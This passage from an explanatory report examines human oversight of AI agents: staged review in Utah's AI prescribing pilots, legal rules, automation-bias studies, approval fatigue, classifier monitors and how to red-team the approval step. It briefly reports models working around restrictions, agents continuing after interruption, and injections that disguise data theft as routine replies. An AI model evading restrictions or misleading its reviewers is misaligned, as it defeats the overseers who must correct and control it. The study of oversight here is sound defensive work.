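The company will probably want all four. The mail server could block attachments to unknown addresses unless the employee approves them, and send internal messages immediately. Someone could read a sample of those internal messages each month, and an administrator would be able to switch the assistant off.

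### Utah's staged acne pilot

A company can also start with strict oversight and loosen it as evidence accumulates. On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI examines photographs of a patient's face, diagnoses acne and prescribes a treatment. Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written, but Nolla's can issue the first one. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages:

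| Patients | What physicians do | Minimum duration |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient | Four weeks |
| Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | Eight weeks |
| Later patients | A physician reviews a 10 percent sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a human | – |

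To move to the next stage, Nolla must reach 95 percent agreement with the physicians, have no serious adverse events and get written approval from the state. The Utah Office of AI Policy also requires that the system has never missed a "hard stop", a condition under which it must block a case or refer it to a person.

Some limits stay in place at every stage. The AI may prescribe only certain creams and other treatments applied to the skin, and it must turn away or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne. These limits keep L small. The office applies a similar principle when it chooses pilots, and is less willing to allow a test when the possible harm is greater or harder to undo.

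The stages also make economic sense. Having two physicians review every case is expensive for a service that costs patients from $4.99 a month. The expense is easier to justify at the start, when the reviews not only catch errors but also show how often the AI makes them. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, but live patients may still differ from test cases, for instance in how well they photograph themselves.

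Meeting the targets is weaker evidence than it may appear. If physicians agree with the AI in 95 of the first 100 cases, the true rate of agreement could still be as low as about 89 percent. If 500 patients have no serious adverse events, the true rate of such events could still be as high as 0.6 percent. That may be acceptable for acne cream, but it would be alarming for a drug that can stop the heart. The agreement rate also doesn't show whether patients got better or whether the disagreements were trivial or dangerous.

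In Doctronic's pilot, the clinicians and the company therefore examine the disagreements. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that Doctronic rated the risk of each one, and that none rated higher than "minor-to-moderate". The state also changed the condition for loosening oversight. Originally, oversight could be loosened after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medicines needs 250 prescriptions before oversight of that group is loosened. This change is sensible because a good record with blood pressure pills is little evidence of how the AI handles psychiatric drugs. Oversight of an office assistant should also be loosened separately for each type of action, so that a record of harmless replies to colleagues doesn't qualify it to make payments.

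Stages can also mislead the public about how much oversight there is. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Doctronic's AI was prescribing with "no doctor required". About three months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a licensed practitioner had to authorise every request. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident by then, but the state had no robust evidence of benefits either. An outside red team had found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse. The office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely, but this is less reassuring about people trying to obtain drugs by fraud, for whom the ban on controlled substances is the more important safeguard.

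Doctors have been critical. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, grants that automated renewals may seem a modest step with possible benefits, but urges caution about letting software issue them on its own. Utah's medical board has raised concerns about how the state supervises the prescribing pilots. The office has since said that outside evaluators will examine new proposals and that independent auditors check the companies' claims against records of the AI's decisions.

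The most useful part of Utah's design may be that it allows oversight to be tightened again. If a patient suffers a severe adverse event, the company must tell the state within 24 hours, pause autonomous prescribing and go back to having physicians review every case. The company with the email assistant could likewise go back to full approval after a successful injection. It should also do so when it replaces the model, because the old model's record may not apply to the new one.

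### What the rules require

Few existing rules on human control require a person to approve each action. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to systems classed as high-risk, such as those used to screen job applicants or decide who receives public benefits. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

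Article 14 requires prior confirmation in one case, when a system identifies someone from biometric data at a distance, for example by matching a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for police, border and asylum authorities where two checks would be disproportionate. In other cases, the form of oversight depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. An ordinary email assistant would fall outside Article 14, but the same assistant might come under it if a company used it to rank job applicants.

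These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on July 27, according to the law firm Cooley. Another firm, DLA Piper, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, such as employment and law enforcement, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety rules, or in their safety components. Until then, a company that follows Article 14 does so voluntarily, unless another law imposes a similar duty.

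The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023, requires that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts from this review some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for a person to handle. In these cases, the military has accepted that waiting for approval could do more harm than the system's errors.

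Nuclear weapons are the clearest case for requiring a human decision. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use them. The possible loss is so large that even a small chance of catching a false alarm could be very valuable. But the statement is not a treaty and has no means of verification. It also covers only the decision to use the weapons, not the information behind it. If an AI system had already misread the radar data, the leader could be deciding based on false information, and d might be very low.

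Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct on September 14, 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page document meant to guide the company's models from 2027. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, calls it a constitution of sorts for those models in Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and completing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. This addresses a real problem, since both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have worked around restrictions that should have stopped them. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so there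 is no evidence of whether its models will follow it.

In his October essay, Nadella proposes controls that should work even if the model does not follow such a code. He argues that companies should treat AI models as insider risks, like employees with access to important systems. Even an honest employee can make a mistake or have her account stolen, so companies limit what she can reach and record what she does. Nadella wants to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". The developer supplies the model, but the company using it decides what it may access and do, and enforces those decisions outside the model.

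Nadella also wants an authorised person to be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task, and opposes making any model responsible for verifying its own work. He accepts that models can check one another, but warns that this can leave a company with one opaque system monitoring another. He does not call for a person to approve every action, and companies don't require approval for everything an employee does either. A finance director can usually order stationery alone but may need a second signature for a large payment.

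## Making human review work, and how it fails

An approval step protects the company only if the reviewer stops harmful actions. The employee with the email assistant may be allowed to refuse any message and still approve the one that sends her tax documents to a stranger. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that human oversight reduces risk only if the overseer meets four conditions.

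| Condition | What the reviewer needs | A typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The ability to change what the system does, or the effects | Machine speed: the message has gone before she can stop it |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the risk and of how to avert it | Missing information: the request doesn't mention the attachment |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive | Approval fatigue: after 80 harmless requests, she clicks without reading |
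| Fitting intentions | The wish to reduce the risk | Pressure to approve: her manager measures how fast she clears the queue |

A stop button does not guarantee causal power. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, includes agents that return control only after a consequential action has begun, and agents that carry on after the user tries to interrupt them. It also includes an example of missing information, in which Lovable's coding agent wrote an access check that let in the people it should have blocked. Nobody noticed, and the faulty check went out in more than 170 apps. An attacker may also cause the reviewer to lack information, since an injection can make the email assistant describe a theft as a routine reply.

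Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue among users of its coding agent, Claude Code, who stop paying close attention to what they approve. Sterz and colleagues treat this kind of lapse as a loss of self-control. Telling a reviewer to concentrate won't fix it if the job is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. An assistant that learned from its user's approvals could therefore come to allow actions that the user approved only because they were tired.

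A reviewer can also have the wrong intentions without malice. The employee is supposed to check the assistant's messages, but she also wants them sent so she can go home. Her company makes this worse if it requires her to write a report when she refuses an action but not when she approves one.

### What people catch when the machine is wrong

Radiologists train for years to spot rare problems, so they should be good at catching a machine's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

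| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This is strong evidence of automation bias. Experience helped, but even the very experienced group, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, got most of the misleading cases wrong. The radiologists always had a suggestion in front of them, so the experiment does not show how well they would have done alone.

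Expertise may protect people better in other tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23 percent of readings, compared with 63 percent without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 63 percent of readings either way. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

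People who approve an agent's actions usually have less time and training than a radiologist. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of the agent's permission requests. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most requests are probably safe. Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks and approved the agent's commands. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed only the on-screen text of one request to show a clearly dangerous command, so approving it did no harm.

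The testers refused 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands. They refused about 17 percent early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects, and people guarding their own files might do better. The decline over a session may not be entirely due to fatigue, because people who click quickly could reach their fiftieth request sooner. Still, with a rate of 13.6 percent, a careful user could catch three times as many dangerous commands and miss most of them.

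Reviewers also find it hard to tell when they have missed something. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each supervise a coding agent on six short programming tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. The participants knew the checks covered only basic functions, yet they fixed the defect in just 28 of 71 cases. In 79 percent of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

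In this experiment, beginners fixed 17 percent of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, though each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A company should therefore choose reviewers who understand the work, and not assume that heavy users of the assistant are good at checking its output.

### When a person improves the result

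*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, measured in standard deviations), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

The result depended on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, adding the AI improved on both (g = 0.46). Where the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe shows both effects:

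| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in images | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

This is probably because people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the system. It suggests asking reviewers about things they know better than the system does, such as what they have promised a customer, rather than whether a line of code is dangerous.

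These averages don't show whether an approval step is worthwhile. The experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, used older AI and mostly measured ordinary performance. A reviewer who makes slightly more errors overall can still be valuable if she prevents one disastrous transfer. In nearly all the experiments, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Only three assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the work beforehand.

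A large Swedish trial did divide some of the work between radiologists and AI, with good results. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with AI or to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. Radiologists found 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without it. In both groups, they correctly cleared 98.5 percent of women without cancer. Cancers that appeared between screenings were somewhat rarer with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women instead of 1.76), though that difference could be due to chance.

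Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes an AI that gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. This cut the reading workload by 44 percent. The AI directed the radiologists' attention to the riskiest cases, whereas the AI in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues suggested an answer.

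The two studies also measured different things, so their findings can both be true. Dratsch and colleagues measured how radiologists perform when the AI is wrong, and made it wrong in 30 percent of the main cases, while the Swedish trial measured overall results with a real system. The very experienced radiologists in the experiment rated about 71 percent of the 40 mammograms correctly. If only one suggestion in 50 had been wrong, and they had trusted the system just as much, they would have scored about 82 percent, and that average would have hidden how badly they did on the misleading cases. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, also cautions against applying the experiment's figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated.

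Security differs from cancer screening because an attacker can choose the cases. Someone attacking the email assistant can keep rewriting a message until both the software and the employee accept it. In security, a reviewer's performance when the software is wrong therefore matters more than her average performance.

### False reassurance and misplaced blame

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws and policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that most research shows people cannot provide the protection these documents expect. In his view, the rules then do harm by making flawed systems seem safe to adopt and reducing the pressure on vendors and policymakers to answer for those systems.

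One of Green's examples is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. Wisconsin's Supreme Court acknowledged the program's flaws but allowed its scores to be considered in sentencing, because judges could still use their own discretion. He also points out that a ban on "solely" automated decisions gives organisations a reason to add a person who approves everything, since even a token reviewer may exempt a system from the ban.

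*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes accidents in which a person with little control over the technology takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people behind it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Elish's main examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank. The instruments misled the operators into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Early news coverage blamed human error, although managers had long ignored problems with the plant's filters, and the control room didn't display what the operators needed to know. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse,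 but objects that the blame stopped with them. In the same way, a company could blame its employee for approving an email when the approval request never showed her the attachment.

Sterz and colleagues partially answer both arguments. They cite cases in which operators did catch an automated system's errors, and they regard the evidence on oversight as mixed. They also note that moral responsibility usually requires causal power, epistemic access and self-control. A reviewer who lacks any of these is therefore not responsible for a failure, though whoever designed her job may be. This answers the moral question well, but a court or a newspaper may still blame her.

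Green proposes that institutions should have to show that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do so. Sterz and colleagues' conditions indicate what that evidence would have to cover, so the two positions are closer than they appear. They differ mainly on how often real organisations will meet the conditions. The results from Claude Code support Green's pessimism about routine approvals, but they are weaker evidence about a specialist who reviews a few important cases a day.

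Reviewers still benefit from feeling answerable for their decisions. In *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch says that this can reduce automation bias. But accountability causes stress, and a reviewer who fears having to justify a refusal may approve an action she doubts. The company could ask her to explain a sample of her approvals as well as her refusals, and accept responsibility for losses from problems that a reasonable reviewer would have missed.

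### Designing the request

The most effective change is often to ask less. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 harmful actions among a much larger number of harmless ones. If a reviewer has to approve everything, she is swamped and catches 20 percent of the harmful actions. Now suppose a filter sends her only suspicious actions, including 90 percent of the harmful ones. With time to read, she catches 60 percent of those:

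**0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54, or 54 percent of all harmful actions**

She now stops 540 harmful actions instead of 200. Of the 460 that still go ahead, the filter missed 100 and she missed 360, so the company would gain more by helping her than by improving the filter. A perfect filter would raise the number stopped only to 600, but if she caught 80 percent of what she saw, it would rise to 720. These numbers are only illustrative, and an attacker who adapts to the filter could reduce the share it catches below 90 percent.

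*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, suggests that agents should confirm the goal and scope before starting a task. Claude Code users seem to pay more attention at that stage, since they reject 39 percent of the agent's plans but only 3 percent of its permission requests. They may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they evidently read them.

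If designers don't reduce the number of approval requests, users will do it themselves. By June 2026, nearly half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written rules that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

#### Stating the consequences

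An employee learns almost nothing from a request that reads "Allow the assistant to send a message?" A better version would be "Send your 2025 tax return to an outside address you have never written to. You cannot undo this." *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing consequences and whether the user can reverse them. Users should also be able to refuse either one action or the whole approach, because an agent that can't email a file may otherwise try to share it through a link.

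The mail software should write this text from the actual command. If the assistant writes it, an attacker who controls the assistant also controls what the reviewer reads.

Giving reviewers more explanation does not always improve their judgment. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues tested a display that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the supporting evidence. Twelve people used it to judge whether an agent had completed web tasks correctly. They identified wrong answers faster, but their overall accuracy rose only from 73 to 77 percent, too small a change to mean much with so few people. When they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident on average with the new display (4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6). The display may have reassured them by putting green ticks next to requirements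 that the agent counted as met, including some that were not.

Dratsch suggests showing how confident an AI system is in each output. Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, neither confidence scores nor explanations made a significant difference. A company should test whether either one helps its reviewers before relying on it.

#### Evidence that doesn't come from the agent

A reviewer who sees only the agent's summary can check only whether it sounds reasonable. The reviewer should also be able to open the attachment and the email that led to the request. For a large payment, she could enter the recipient's account number herself from the company's own records, and the software could compare it with the one the agent used.

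Another approach is for the person and the machine to judge separately. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes studies that use AI this way. In one, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI gave a high score, the mammogram went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This worked better than the usual reading by two radiologists. Because the radiologists first judged each mammogram without the AI, they were less likely to repeat its mistakes. Independent judgement takes longer, and people tend to like such systems less, so it makes most sense for expensive or irreversible actions.

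#### Time and second opinions

In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into repairing the defect, so a compulsory wait would not necessarily produce the same improvement. But reviewers do need enough time to look, and 300 requests a day at two minutes each would take one reviewer ten hours. When nobody answers a request in time, the action should stay on hold. Otherwise, an attacker could get it through by filling the queue.

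Most developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* found supervising agents demanding even when their workload fell. The study recommends that managers count supervision as work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research into job design, suggests that people may be more willing to do the job properly if they find it satisfying.

A second reviewer helps most if she makes different mistakes from the first. If two people each catch 60 percent of harmful actions independently, together they catch 84 percent. But they will often miss the same ones, because they read the same misleading request or each rely on the other to be careful. In the Claude Code experiment, the dangerous commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people to catch too. The classifier let 116 of them through, and the testers refused only six,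 or about 5 percent, compared with their overall rate of 13.6 percent. It is therefore better to give the second reviewer different information, for instance by asking someone in finance to check a payment against the contract.

#### Planted test cases

Reviewers who almost never see a harmful request come to expect harmless ones. The company can add fake harmful requests to the queue and tell reviewers immediately whether they caught them. This may help, but the effect could be brief. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people caught 12 of 24 hidden defects right after a task in which the agent had visibly failed. When the agent completed one task correctly in between, they caught 1 of 11. The samples are small, but they suggest that planting one fake request a month won't keep reviewers alert.

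Feedback may have a more lasting effect. Participants fixed 28 percent of the hidden defects in the first half of the experiment and 51 percent in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. Everyone received this feedback, so the improvement could also have come from practice.

### Automated reviewers

Anthropic addresses approval fatigue by letting a classifier make most of the decisions. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to manual approval. The classifier is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address.

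Apollo Research attacked the classifier with artificial examples, and Anthropic used the results to strengthen it. The share of attacks that got through fell from 12 to 7 percent across the original set and another that Anthropic never saw. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

When OpenAI's monitor pauses GPT-6 Astra in ChatGPT or the company's coding product, the user may have to review the action before the task continues. In software that connects to the model directly, the task stops. OpenAI expects some false alarms, including in long tasks and in work with no obvious connection to security.

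This arrangement puts the reviewer's attention where it is most likely to matter, but it also makes her dependent on the monitor. If she sees only the actions the monitor has paused, she cannot catch the ones it missed, and she may take the absence of an alert as proof that all is well. Green describes this as a form of automation bias, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no warning. He also notes that automating part of a job can weaken people's skills and make the remaining part harder. The reviewer gets less practice, but the cases that reach her are the ones the monitor flagged as suspicious.

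False alarms make this worse. Suppose 99 of every 100 pauses interrupt legitimate work. A user who always clicks "continue" will be right 99 times and save herself a lot of trouble, but she will also approve the one action that the monitor correctly stopped. Because she also wants the task finished, the company should send decisions about the most dangerous actions to someone who doesn't benefit from a quick approval.

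People should also review a random sample of the actions that the monitor allowed, which requires logging them. Only 20 percent of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* logged or audited their agents' actions. Someone has to read the logs promptly, as the two-month delay over the false police tip showed.

### Red-teaming the human step

A red team can test an approval step much as it tests a model. The system under attack then includes the reviewer, her screen, the number of requests she receives and the rules she works under. For the email assistant, the team might model the attacker as a stranger who can write emails but cannot change the mail software. He succeeds if the employee approves a message that sends him the dummy tax document.

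The testers should try the methods a real attacker would use. They could present the theft as a routine reply, place it after 60 harmless requests or just before the end of the working day, or split it into steps that each look innocent. As in Anthropic's experiment, they can change only the text of a request, so nothing happens if the reviewer approves it. Staff should know that tests take place, but not when.

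The main result is the detection rate, the share of planted harmful requests that the reviewers refuse. The testers should report it separately for each kind of attack, and for early and late in a session, because an average could hide the collapse that Anthropic found after 50 requests. They also need enough planted requests to estimate the rate precisely. If reviewers catch 30 of 50, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate is about 45 to 74 percent. If they catch 120 of 200, it narrows to about 53 to 67 percent. Testers would still learn little about the rest of the staff from many tests on the same two people.

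A reviewer could achieve a perfect detection rate by refusing everything, so the testers should include unusual but legitimate requests and count how many she refuses. They should also check that a refusal stops the action and that the agent doesn't then complete it another way. Asking reviewers how confident they feel can't replace these tests, because participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study were confident even when they were wrong.

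Planting requests in live work takes time, and a company may want to compare several designs first. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) used a quicker method, in which participants watched videos of an agent working on deliberately manipulative web pages. Letting the video continue counted as approval, and skipping ahead counted as disagreement. People watching a video have little else to do, so they will probably catch more than they would during a normal working day.

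The testers should also measure how much the reviewer adds to the other safeguards. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier alone stopped 89.0 percent of the dangerous commands. Blocking every command that either the classifier or the tester refused would have stopped 89.6 percent. At that level, human review would interrupt the company's work many times while stopping almost no additional dangerous commands.

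The measured catch rate can then replace the guess in the approval rule. In the earlier example, reviewing a $2 million transfer was worthwhile only if the reviewer caught at least 7.5 percent of harmful transfers. Anthropic's testers would have met that threshold at the start of a session but not after 50 requests. A company with similar results could limit how many requests each person handles and measure the catch rate again.
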